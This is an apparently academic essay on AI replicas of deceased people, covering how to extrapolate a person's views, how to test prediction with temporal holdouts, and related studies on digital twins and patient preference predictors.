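Connie Rosati's 1995 objection about authority is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu says the difficulty is that the theory identifies a person with her current motivations, although she may hold an ideal of who to be that conflicts with them. Beaulieu responds by counting such ideals among the person's motivations. Margaret's hope of not becoming a teacher who objects to new things is an ideal of this kind, and because she wrote it down, an operator can use it without inventing an improved version of her.

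*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories based on actual, informed and ideal preferences, and defends the informed kind. There is a similar case for having a replica correct a person's information but leave her character alone. Historical Figures Chat changed the character instead when its Himmler expressed regret for the Holocaust. Himmler knew what he had done, so new information could not explain the regret.

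### Combining preferences that conflict

Correct facts don't settle whether Margaret cared more about attention or trust. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a method for conflicts like this. It starts from partial preferences, which *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes as simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to the mental picture the person had when making it. The method places preferences about preferences, such as wishing to be less suspicious of novelty, above preferences about the world, whose weights they can raise or lower. It then adds everything up into a single scale for ranking outcomes.

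Tying each preference to a mental picture helps in interpreting old opinions. When Margaret objected to "phones" in 2005, she pictured pupils texting under the desk. An operator who knows this can extend her objection to anything that lets children message each other in secret, including a laptop, but needn't extend it to everything people now call a phone.

This small example of the sum uses invented numbers. Margaret has three relevant preferences, and each policy gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it satisfies each one. Her dislike of gadgets starts with a weight of 4, but her wish not to object to things for being new lowers that weight to 1.

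| What she cared about | Weight | Total ban | Phones off, in bags | Phones on desks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided attention | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Trusting children with temptation | 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Dislike of gadgets | 4, lowered to 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total before lowering | | 9.0 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Total after lowering | | 6.0 | 6.4 | 3.0 |

The ban wins at first. Once Margaret's dislike is given less weight because of her own wish, the compromise wins narrowly. One clear advantage of the method is that the correction is based on her stated ideal rather than the operator's ideals.

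The weak point is the choice of weights. If attention has a weight of 8 instead of 5, the ban wins again, by 9.0 to 8.8. Nothing in Margaret's papers fixes that number, and an operator can find weights that produce whichever result they prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a deeper criticism, that putting values on a single scale overlooks the possibility that some are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. Margaret may never have had a rate for trading attention for trust. She may have decided each case as it came up, considering the particular child involved.

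The sum is still useful as a check. If one policy wins under every reasonable set of weights, the conflict in the record doesn't affect the answer. If small changes to the weights change the winner, as they do here, the operator should report the conflict rather than the winner.

### Extrapolating from one person

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) went furthest in addressing what people would think after years of reflection. It proposes that a superintelligent AI should begin from what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. The AI would act on the wishes that different people's extrapolations share. A replica represents only one person, so it doesn't need to find agreement between people, but it can use the method for extrapolating an individual's wishes.

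Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. If someone gave Fred box A, they would follow his request but he wouldn't get the diamond. Hardly anyone would object to saying that Fred "wants box B", because knowing where the diamond is would change him so little. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer and asks how Fred would want someone to program a benevolent AI. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different versions of him would probably write different programs.

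Yudkowsky describes an extrapolation with three measures, which he calls ad hoc. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the person contradicts herself, as when she would complain no matter which outcome she got.

| Extrapolation for Margaret | Distance | Spread | Muddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her reason doesn't cover a phone that can't receive messages | Short: she would probably agree at once | Low | Low |
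| Pupils may keep phones off, in bags | Short to medium: she might need persuading | Moderate | Moderate, since attention and trust conflict |
| Schools should give up classrooms, so the question lapses | Long: she might not see how anyone got there | High | Unknown |

Yudkowsky's rule for everyday life is stricter than the proposal for AI. One person helping another should not extrapolate past the point where the other "would readily agree", because people predict each other badly and like to interfere for other people's good. If the other person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. The dead can't disagree, so nobody can check whether an operator has passed that point, which is a reason to extrapolate less for them.

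Yudkowsky also proposes that a distant extrapolation should have more power to prevent an action than to demand one, since "don't do that" requires less precision than "do this". Similarly, an operator can use a doubtful extrapolation as a reason to add context to an old view. If Margaret would probably have wanted to soften her words about her immigrant pupils, the operator has reason to present the 1976 letter with care, but not enough reason to have the replica apologise for it. Where spread and muddle are high, Yudkowsky's AI would leave the problem pending and ask a programmer rather than guess.

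### When reflection has no single end

All of this assumes that reflection leads to one particular view, but people can reach different views from the same information depending on the order in which they meet it. If Margaret read the attention research first, she might see the deaf pupil's captions as an exception to a sound rule. If she taught the pupil first, she might see the attention research as an argument for better-designed phones.

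Choosing the right route requires a standard, and every candidate has a problem. "Full information" doesn't determine how to weigh attention against trust. Margaret's own ideas about how to reflect might settle the choice, but she may have had several, or mistaken ones. Asking how she would want to reflect after reflecting well is circular, because it presupposes the procedure it is meant to find. Further rounds of checking only postpone the problem, since someone can always ask whether the last round was sound.

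The best reply is that the routes don't have to agree on everything. Margaret's possible later selves may disagree about whether children can keep phones in their bags and still all reject hitting children who bring them. An operator can run several extrapolations, each with the material in a different order and a briefing from someone who disagrees with the others, and keep only the conclusions that every run reaches. On many questions there will be few of these, which is useful to know. Agreement among the runs isn't proof, since one host model's tendencies may explain it if that model produces all the runs.

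Some people would go further and deny that the reflective answer is there to discover. On their view, reflecting on one's values is partly deciding who to be, so part of the answer doesn't exist until the person decides. An operator doesn't have to accept this in general to see why it matters for the dead. If part of the answer depends on a decision that Margaret never made, the AI can't find it, even with more computing power.

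### When the idealised person is someone else

A person who has thought for another forty years may have little in common with the one who wrote the letters. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders about the long-run behaviour of a mathematical grid. Enough education might turn the first into the second, but a replica of the hunter-gatherer that talked about grids would not represent him. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* expresses the underlying intuition as a requirement that the goals used to judge how well a person's life goes not be "completely alien" to the person's own.

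Real people change just as much. Margaret at 70 was very different from Margaret at 20, and people still accept her later letters as hers. But she went through each change herself and could have resisted any of them, whereas she has no part in the changes a simulation makes to her views. Some philosophers also treat the connection between earlier and later selves as a matter of degree. On that view, there may be no definite point at which the simulated Margaret stops being Margaret.

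Yudkowsky's measure of distance is more practical for the operator than a theory of identity. An answer passes if the Margaret of the record would readily accept it as her own after a short explanation. This test can exclude changes she would really have gone through, but a replica that misses a real change does less damage than one that invents a change, because the dated record remains true.

### When the operator's opinions count as facts

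An operator can insert opinions into a replica by presenting them as better information. Suppose Margaret's son sells educational software. He gives the host model ten articles on the benefits of phones in lessons, and the replica reports that his mother, properly informed, would welcome phones in class. Even if every article is accurate, he has chosen which facts the replica sees, and he may have included opinions such as "bans are outdated".

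No selection of facts is neutral, so the operator can limit this problem but not remove it. The operator can restrict corrections to checkable statements that bear on a reason the person gave. For Margaret, those are facts about messages in class. Someone with the opposite opinion can then prepare a second briefing. If the replica gives the same answer after the son's briefing as it does after one from a headteacher who hates phones, their opinions probably didn't decide it. Different answers would mean the replica has been repeating the opinions of whoever briefed it.

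The same caution applies to proposals to simulate how someone's views change over time. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a "digital life model", which would combine a model of someone's current values with evidence about how similar people's outlooks changed in comparable situations. It is meant to help living adults think about how they might later see a decision. A digital life model of Margaret would start from her views, but the changes it added would be based on other people. The AI could reasonably tell a grandchild that teachers like her often became stricter about phones, but it would be misleading to say that Margaret herself had changed her mind.

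### When the reasons leave several options open

Kozlovski and colleagues argue that even if an operator avoided all these problems and knew everything about Margaret's values, those values might not determine an answer. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who believed that people usually have several options that are reasonable to choose and not unreasonable to refuse. They call this rational indeterminacy. More information doesn't help, because even when all the person's reasons are known, they don't single out one option.

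The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in such cases, when reasons don't settle a choice, people shape who they are by committing to an option. If Margaret had chosen phones in bags over a ban, the choice might have become part of the kind of teacher she was. When a replica picks one, the choice belongs to the system. At best it simulates something she might have said, although developers' marketing often suggests that a replica does what the person would have done.

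A replica's repeated choices can also drift away from the person, and a simple calculation shows how much this depends on the design. Suppose Margaret's reasons allow either a strict or a lenient answer to each of a hundred questions. The replica starts with one strict and one lenient passage to imitate, and the chance that it gives a strict answer equals the share of its passages that are strict.

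| Design | Chance that 40 to 60 of the 100 answers are lenient |
|---|---|
| The replica always returns to the two original passages | 96% |
| Each new answer joins the passages it imitates | 21% |

In the first design, every answer is a coin toss, and the total stays near 50. In the second, early random answers make similar answers more likely later, and every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The replica could turn Margaret into a disciplinarian or a pushover even if every answer it gave was consistent with her reasons.

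Returning to the original passages removes this feedback but not a steady bias. If the host model gives the lenient answer 80% of the time, about eighty of the hundred answers will be lenient however often the system rereads the sources. Kozlovski and colleagues don't think drift is technically insurmountable, but they point out that designers have to decide how the system behaves in such cases, even if only by neglect. These decisions include whether it should give the same answer every time or vary among the plausible ones, and whether its past choices should influence later ones.

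Giving the same answer every time is easier on the listener, but it makes an arbitrary choice look like a settled conviction. Varying the answer better reflects the lack of a single right answer, though a grandchild who asks twice will think the program is broken. A replica that only gives opinions doesn't have to choose, so it can do better by reporting that what Margaret wrote supports both banning phones and allowing them in bags. A replica that answers a living person's email may have to accept or refuse an invitation, but that person can make the choice.

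### How far a replica may go

The four questions don't necessarily become steadily riskier, because correcting the facts is often safer than predicting what the person would say today. "Her reason was texting, and these phones can't receive texts" follows from the memo, but "She would still want a ban" needs evidence that the model can predict how this particular woman would behave.

The following rule assumes that the person's instructions allow extrapolation at all.

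| Question | What the operator needs first | What the replica may attribute |
|---|---|---|
| With correct facts | A reason in the record, a checkable fact that bears on it, and the same result from opposed briefings | How the reason applies now |
| If asked today | A related recorded view or conviction, no sign that the person was moving away from it, and evidence that the model predicts this person well | A prediction, kept separate from the recorded view |
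| After resolving contradictions | The person's own ranking of the conflicting values, or a result that holds under every reasonable weighting | The resolution if the evidence supports one; otherwise both sides of the conflict |
| After years of reflection | Nothing the record could supply for someone who has died | No view; doubts about an old view may justify adding context |

The operator should also keep every extrapolated answer out of the material that later answers draw on.

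If the person is still alive, someone can ask her what she thinks now, and her answer replaces the estimate with a new recorded view. She can also do some of the reflecting herself, though she can't say in advance what she would think after ten more years of it.

Under the rule, the program may tell Margaret's grandchild that in 2005 she wanted phones kept out of class because pupils texted each other, and that this reason doesn't apply to a phone that can't receive messages. It may add that she also wrote about trusting children with temptation and never reconciled the two views. If the model has predicted her other views well, the program may also offer a guess that she would still have wanted a ban.

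Her view of AI tutors is harder to predict, because she left no opinion about them and so no reasoning to update. Any prediction would have to start from her general convictions about attention and trust, which are as consistent with approving of a tutor that keeps each child absorbed as with objecting to one that never leaves a child alone.

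## Measuring how well a model predicts a person's later views

An operator who wants a replica to predict what Margaret would say about phones today needs evidence that the model can predict her views. The operator can use a temporal holdout, which means giving the model only what she wrote before a certain date and checking whether it predicts opinions she expressed later. This is a stricter test than asking her family whether a few answers sound right, which isn't enough.

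The test covers only predictions of what she would say if asked. Estimates of the views she would have reached with perfect information or years of reflection can't be checked this way, because nobody's papers contain such views.

### Running the test on one archive

1. Choose a cutoff date with plenty of writing on both sides. Margaret died in 2021, so a replica that answers questions in 2026 has to predict about five years ahead. The opinions used for the test should therefore date from about five years after the cutoff.
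2. Hide everything she wrote after that date, along with any profile of her that a relative or a model based on the complete record.
3. Turn each hidden opinion into a neutral question that gives its date, such as "It is 2017. Should the country build more nuclear plants?"
4. Put each question to the replica several times, and save the answers before comparing them with anything.
5. Collect two baselines. One is the host model's answer when it knows nothing about the person. The other is her last recorded view from before the cutoff, carried forward unchanged.
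6. Compare all three sets of answers with what she wrote.

The uninformed model shows how well her later views can be predicted from a general sense of what people think. If it matches 70% of them and the replica also matches 70%, her letters didn't improve the replica's accuracy. The carried-forward view shows how well the operator would have done by quoting her instead of predicting. It also helps to test the replica with a stranger's letters in place of hers. If its score barely drops, it wasn't using much that was specific to her.

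With a cutoff at the end of 2010, Margaret's papers contain only her 1989 view on nuclear power, and carrying it forward gives the wrong answer for 2014. With a cutoff at the end of 2015, carrying forward her latest view, from 2014, gives the right answer for 2017. Her papers allow almost no other tests, since she wrote about phones only once and never about AI tutors. Someone who left forty years of email might supply hundreds of questions.

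Later information can also enter the test through the host model's training data. If the source person was a public figure, that data may include her later articles, and the model could then reproduce her new opinion while appearing to predict it. Private letters are less likely to be in the training data, but the model will still have information about later events in the world. Asai and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore such events works only some of the time.

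### Why changed opinions need their own score

People keep most of their opinions for years, so a replica that only repeats old views can get a high total score. That score would not measure how well the replica predicts the opinions the family needs it to predict. In this invented example, a woman answered the same 100 yes-or-no questions before and after the cutoff. She kept her view on 85 and changed it on 15.

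| Method | Right where she kept her view (of 85) | Right where she changed it (of 15) | Total right | Times it departed from her old view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last view carried forward | 85 | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| Host model told nothing | 48 | 8 | 56 | 45 |
| Replica | 79 | 9 | 88 | 15 |

Assuming her views stayed the same scores 85% but misses all fifteen changes. The replica scores 88% because it correctly predicted nine of them but also predicted six changes that never happened. On yes-or-no questions, its lead over the old views is always the number of correct departures minus the number of wrong ones, here 9 − 6 = 3. So a replica is worth using for prediction only if more than half of its departures from the record are correct.

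The uninformed model got eight of the changed answers right, compared with nine for the replica. This can easily happen when someone's opinions move with public opinion, because a host model tends to give the views that are common now. But the uninformed model departed from her old views 45 times, and only 18% of those departures were right, compared with 60% for the replica. The replica had learned something about which of her views would change. An operator who looked only at the changed questions would have missed this.

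Fifteen changes are too few to measure the replica's success rate on changed views reliably. With nine right out of fifteen, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 84%. The operator can repeat the test with other cutoff dates, but the same few changes of mind will recur across those tests. People also contradict themselves even within days, so some of the apparent changes will be slips that no model can be expected to predict.

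Questions on which the person had no earlier view form a separate group. There is no earlier answer to carry forward, so the replica can be compared only with the uninformed model. Most published tests use questions of this kind, even when they hold out later answers. They measure how well a model extends a person's views to new questions, which would help in judging its predictions about AI tutors but not about a possible change of mind on phones.

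### The Dutch panel study

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a large temporal holdout on the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch households repeatedly. They built personas from answers given before 2023 and compared the personas' predictions with the same people's later answers. They sampled 500 people for each of two tasks from the 6,276 with usable records. The samples kept the panel's mix of ages, genders and household types, but within each group they favoured people who had answered the most questions.

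The panel has core questionnaires, which repeat questions on subjects such as health, politics and religion, and one-off questionnaires on topical subjects. In the core task, models received a person's earlier one-off answers and predicted her core answers from 2023. In the one-off task, they received her most recent core answers and predicted her one-off answers from 2023 and 2024. Every question had a fixed list of possible answers.

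Each persona was a prompt, and nobody fine-tuned a model. The simplest version contained 34 background facts, such as age, income bracket and household composition. The next added a profile of up to 1,500 words, in which GPT-5.4 described the person's values, biases and ways of deciding, based on her earlier answers. Two further versions also retrieved up to 20 of those answers, either because they shared words with the new questions or because they were close in meaning. These are the average shares of each person's core answers that the models matched exactly:

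| What the model knew | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Background and profile | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| The same, plus answers with shared words | 52.9% | 53.6% | 51.0% |
| The same, plus answers with similar meaning | 53.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% |

The best persona matched 53.6% of answers, against 47.8% for a model that knew nothing about the person. Part of that gap arises because the two figures come from different models. Within GPT-5.4, the gain was 5.3 points, of which background facts about the person supplied 2.9 and all their earlier survey answers added only 2.4. On the one-off questions, the gain was smaller, from 44.5% to 46.7% at best, and retrieving earlier answers brought no clear benefit.

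The personas did best on questions where most people agree, and for people who usually give common answers. In the one-off task, the best set-up scored about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 when both conditions held, and the score fell as questions became more divisive or people more unusual. Yes-or-no questions were easier than those with many options. Age, gender and household type made little difference. These results are discouraging for families, because relatives often most want to hear a person's unusual opinions.

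The personas' answers were closest to real people's on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. They were furthest off on personality and on social integration and leisure, which depend more on everyday experience. But this ranking compares the overall spread of answers rather than each person's answers, so a set of personas could match the exact share of Dutch people who want lower taxes while assigning that opinion to the wrong people. When Jia and colleagues sorted people into groups with similar answers, the personas' groups mostly had little relation to the real ones.

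The researchers also tested whether they could tell in advance which predictions would be right. For one GPT-5.4 set-up, a statistical model using only the form of the question and facts about the respondent was correct 68.5% of the time, compared with about 53% for always assuming the prediction was right. An operator could use a similar model to identify questions that a replica is likely to get wrong.

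The study doesn't compare the personas' predictions with respondents' own earlier answers, which would be the most useful comparison for changed opinions. The core questions repeat, so many respondents had presumably answered them before 2023, but Jia and colleagues didn't give those answers to the core personas, use them as a baseline, or score changed answers separately. They rejected baselines such as the most common answer because computing one requires the answers the model is supposed to predict. That objection doesn't apply to what the same person said a few years earlier. If repeating the earlier answers would have matched 70% of the new ones, they would be a better predictor than a persona that matched 53.6%.

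### Predicting stances on Hacker News

People who write letters or posts choose what to discuss and how, rather than picking from a survey's ready-made answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prediction in this setting in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* They collected the comment histories of 500 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and had GPT-5.5 identify the central question in each discussion and the positions people might take on it, an average of about six per discussion. A model then read a user's earlier comments and predicted which position the user would take in a new discussion.

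The main test had 781 predictions for 243 users. When prompted directly, Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 27.5% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.5% and the much smaller Qwen3-8B 26.9%. Random guessing among six positions would be right about 17% of the time. More elaborate methods scored between about 20% and 28%, so neither a larger model nor more computation reliably improved accuracy.

Several of those methods had the model answer each question repeatedly and checked whether its answers agreed. In one version, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave four answers per question, but they contained only 1.29 different positions on average, and on about two-thirds of questions none of the four was right. A replica that gives the same answer twenty times may therefore still be wrong about the person. When the researchers pushed the model to produce more varied answers, the right position appeared among them 73% of the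 time, but the model then picked it in only about a third of those cases.

Training Qwen3-8B on real comments and their positions made it better at imitating the comments but worse at predicting the positions. In a matched test, it was right 19.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% without the training. The training used many people's comments, so the result doesn't show what would happen with one person's letters. But it is a reason not to treat a convincing style as evidence that a model has someone's opinions right.

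Zhao and colleagues got their best result, 28.0%, by having the model judge separately how far each old comment supported each position, then combining those judgements with its direct prediction. When those judgements were based on another user's comments, the score fell to 25.7%, a difference too small to be statistically conclusive. This was only a partial version of the stranger's-letters check, because the direct prediction still used the right person's history.

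Choosing a user's most recent comments worked about as well as choosing those most similar to the new discussion (27.9% against 28.0%), which is mildly encouraging for an operator who wants to favour recent writing. But the users were joining new discussions rather than returning to questions they had already answered, so the study can't show whether recent comments help a model detect a change of mind.

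### The 85% figure and later digital twins

Much of the optimism about simulating individuals comes from a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google DeepMind. They interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then simulated each person. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that the agents matched people's answers to a major American social survey about 85% as consistently as people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.

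The 85% score is relative to how often people repeated their own answers after two weeks. If they repeated 80% of them, for example, a score of 85% would mean that the agents matched 68% of the answers (0.85 × 80%). This adjustment is fair, because nobody can predict answers that people themselves don't repeat. But the adjusted score isn't comparable with the raw percentages in most other studies, and consistency over two weeks is weak evidence of what people will think ten years later.

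Later work produced similar raw scores. Olivier Toubia and colleagues published survey answers from more than 2,000 Americans for making digital twins, and reported 71.72% accuracy for their own twins. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used the same data with six models and got between 67.8% and 72.0% on 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on errors of judgement.

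Despite their accuracy, the twins were poor at predicting which people would give higher answers than others on a single question. The correlations were mostly below 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match, and on about half the tasks they were no better than random answers could produce. The twins were better at predicting the pattern of one person's answers across several questions, but a model can predict some of that pattern from what most people prefer.

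The twins were also too rational. In one task, people see an arbitrary number and then estimate how many countries there are in Africa. Their estimates usually shift towards the number they saw, but almost every twin running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54. A replica with this habit would confuse what Margaret would say with what she would say if her facts were corrected, and an operator needs to keep these separate.

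Zhang and Ma also tested whether twins respond to the date, using a survey of Americans conducted in 16 rounds between April 2020 and January 2021, when news about COVID-19 was changing fast. For the round of 8 August 2020, they varied whether the prompt gave the date and described the state of the pandemic. Some versions gave a false date or described an invented epidemic. The twins' accuracy hardly changed, staying between 76.5% and 77.0% with DeepSeek V4-Flash and between 78.4% and 78.8% with Gemma-4-31B. Only one of the four models, gpt-oss-120b, did somewhat worse with false information. Adding correct dates and context across all 16 rounds didn't consistently improve accuracy either.

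The models usually answered check questions about the date correctly, but the date barely affected their predictions of what a particular person would say. The design may understate how much dates matter, because each twin already had other answers that its person gave in the same round, including answers about the pandemic, so the date may have added little information. Margaret's replica would have no such answers, since she gave none in 2026. For her, the result is mainly a reason not to assume that writing "It is 2026" in a prompt will make the replica's answers match her views in 2026.

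Giving the twins more information helped only if it was relevant. In a test of personality questions, twins given only the answers most closely related to the traits did nearly as well as twins given everything, while twins given only demographic facts did much worse. An operator could start with the passages closest to the question and use a holdout to check whether the rest of the archive improves predictions.

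### How well relatives predict patients

For decades, medical researchers have tested how well relatives predict patients' choices. They give hypothetical scenarios to people who can still decide for themselves and separately ask their relatives to predict the answers, because an unconscious patient can't say whether a prediction was right.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, which compared 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 patients and their surrogates, the people who would decide for them. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that the surrogates were right 68% of the time. In a later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

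These figures need baselines too. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients considered whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Their surrogates predicted the answer with 96% accuracy, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" every time would have been more accurate. The researchers also calculated kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. It was only 0.18 for this question and lower for the others.

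Discussing a patient's wishes beforehand doesn't reliably make surrogates' predictions more accurate. The review of 16 studies found no significant improvement, although in one small study in the dementia review, surrogates who had discussed the matter were more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know. This matters for families who check a replica by asking whoever knew the person best. Margaret's daughter Ruth can say whether an answer surprises her, but her approval is itself a prediction that may not be very accurate.

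### A predictor trained on the patient's own words

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model on a patient's own writing and other data, including emails, medical records, questionnaires and social media posts. The model, called the P4, would be something close to a replica of the patient. It would estimate which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide, and how certain she was about both. Many people seem open to preference predictors in general. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want doctors to use one for them if they were incapacitated.

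Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had earlier criticised the P4 proposal, built the nearest thing to a working version with colleagues. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes their prototype, which used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a study of health and ageing. It reached an accuracy of up to 70.6%, performing at least as well as typical surrogates in published studies. However, it isn't a test of the P4 because it was not a language model trained on one patient's writing.

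Earp and colleagues expect that personal data would raise accuracy further, "possibly by a significant margin". The Dutch study gives some reason to doubt this, because adding people's earlier answers to their background facts improved its predictions only a little, though those answers weren't about medical treatment. Earp and colleagues also argue that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% from Park's study is adjusted for people's own inconsistency and the surrogates' 68% isn't, so the apparent 17-point lead could mostly disappear if both were measured the same way.

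They are more convincing on how to test such a system. They concede that nobody can confirm what an unconscious patient would have wanted, and that illness may change even a patient who recovers. They propose comparing predictors and surrogates on hypothetical scenarios. Where possible, they would also have researchers follow people who are close to losing capacity, make predictions from earlier data, and compare those predictions with what the patients say shortly before the loss or after recovery. This would be a temporal holdout on the decisions that matter, and researchers could score it separately for patients who had changed their minds.

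However, this test doesn't match their stated aim. They want the P4 to predict what fits a patient's deeper values, even where she would have chosen otherwise. Their example is a patient who refuses drugs given through a vein because of a morbid fear of needles. If the P4 recommended the drugs, that would count as an error in a test based on her stated choices. Before scoring a replica's answers, an operator should decide whether it is meant to predict the person's stated choices or what fits their deeper values.

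### Which replies work for changed opinions

Critics of the P4 object that much of its data may be inauthentic because people curate how they present themselves online. Earp and colleagues reply that the system could use other sources, that some people express themselves more honestly online, and that patients also say what others want to hear when planning care with doctors. These are fair answers to the claim that social media posts are uniquely unreliable, but they don't help an operator identify which of two conflicting statements was sincere. Evidence that a person is generally frank online doesn't show whether she meant a particular post from 2012.

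Another objection is that stored data are static, while a loss, a conversion or a new relationship can transform a person. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives also rely on "static memories" of old conversations, and that the P4 could draw on far more material, including messages from the patient's last weeks. This answer is convincing when the alternative is a surrogate who hasn't spoken to the patient for years. But when opinions have changed, the amount of material matters less than whether the system gives the new statements enough weight, because thirty years of emails may contain hundreds of examples of the old view and two of the new one.

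Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, illustrates this problem with an invented patient called Alice. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated that teaching. Recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. Marchegiani argues that a fine-tuned model would reproduce the view Alice expressed more often and predict that she wanted to stay on life support.

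In their original proposal, Earp and colleagues suggested training the model more often on the most relevant sources. This wouldn't make the model favor Alice's later view, because both views appear in private conversations from the same period. They also said the system should respect a patient's request to leave out old posts that no longer reflect her values. That works well for someone who foresees the problem, but Alice hadn't told her family that she was changing, let alone cleaned up her archive.

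Marchegiani proposes retrieving the patient's statements for and against a treatment and showing them word for word, with dates and settings. She argues that people can read any good evidence in an archive themselves, and that without good evidence the P4 will fill the gap with what people in general think. Starke and Jox had similarly worried that the model might fall back on common opinions, and Earp and colleagues replied that this was a technical problem to be settled by experiment. The experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues give the worry some support, since their models fine-tuned in the ordinary way gave up most of a character's false beliefs after one mild objection.

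Her choice between "unnecessary" and "unhelpful" is too stark, because much evidence lies somewhere in between. For example, several remarks about independence might help predict a choice about life support without settling it. An operator can also preserve the dates by putting dated passages in the model's context window or including the dates in its training text. Whether the model then gives a recent doubt the right weight is an empirical question, and Alice's case is only an argument about what would happen.

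Earp and colleagues' most general reply is that a predictor should be compared with the alternatives, not with perfection. That is persuasive in a hospital, where the alternative may be a distressed relative's guess. For a replica, the alternative is usually a dated quotation, which can be hard to beat. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review that found that about 30% of patients changed their treatment preferences unpredictably. Repeating each patient's last known wish would then be right for roughly 70% of them, about the same as the prototype's 70.6%. The two figures come from different people and questions, so they don't show that the methods are equally good, but they do show why every such test should also measure how well the person's last known view predicts their later one.

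A fair test of the P4 on changed opinions would recruit people like Alice, who had left a church or reversed a long-held position, and hide their latest statements. It would then compare how well a fine-tuned model, a model given dated passages, and the person's last remaining recorded view predict those statements. Until a replica has passed such a test, Margaret's family has no good reason to believe its prediction that she would have changed her mind.

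## Declining to answer and labelling guesses

Few families have enough dated letters to test whether a replica can predict a relative's opinions. If someone asks for a view the record doesn't contain, the replica has to decline or offer a guess that nobody has tested.

The simplest reason to decline a question is that nothing in the record bears on it. Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese adviser on university admissions, died in March 2026, and within weeks developers released AI personas based on his books, interviews and speeches. In *His Name, Their Judgment*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied posts about these personas on the social network Xiaohongshu. A few posts warned about videos in which an AI Zhang predicted exam essay topics. Zhang's advice on choosing a degree is not evidence of what examiners will ask.

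The person may also have put a subject off limits. Margaret told the program not to discuss her marriage, so it should decline questions about it even if one of her letters contains the exact answer.

On phones in class, her notes show that she valued both undivided attention and trusting children with temptation, and she never ranked the two. The program can report both convictions but should decline to choose between them.

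Sometimes there is evidence, but too little for the decision that depends on it. Suppose Margaret's family is dividing up her furniture and asks the replica who should have the piano. One fond remark she made about a grandson's playing is worth mentioning in conversation, but it shouldn't decide who gets the piano.

### Ways of declining

Margaret's papers don't mention electric cars. If a grandchild asks what she thought of them, the program could respond in any of these ways:

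| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | I can't answer that. |
| Statement about the record | I can't find anything about electric cars in Margaret's papers. |
| Related passage | I can't find anything about electric cars in Margaret's papers. In 2017 she argued for more nuclear plants because of climate change. |
| Labelled estimate | The same, followed by: "She might have thought electric cars were a good idea too, but that is a guess." |

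A bare refusal leaves the grandchild wondering whether the program is broken, the subject is forbidden or Margaret had no opinion. Refusing works best on forbidden subjects, when the program gives the reason: "Margaret asked this program not to discuss her marriage." Claiming that she never wrote about her marriage would be a lie if her letters mention it. The program should also decline harmless questions about the marriage, because if it answers questions about the wedding but not about an affair, the refusal will suggest there was one.

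Showing related passages is often the most useful response, because the grandchild gets Margaret's own words and can draw her own conclusion. But the choice of passage can hint at an answer. Quoting Margaret on climate change, for example, suggests she would have approved of electric cars. If she had also complained about the price of new cars, the program should show both remarks.

### Answering only from recordings

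Dimensions in Testimony, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation, lets museum visitors question recordings of Holocaust survivors and other witnesses. An interviewer asks each witness about 1,000 questions and records every answer as a separate clip. As with StoryFile, software then plays the clip that best matches a visitor's question. The foundation promises witnesses and their families that it won't alter any answer, and the system can't compose new ones.

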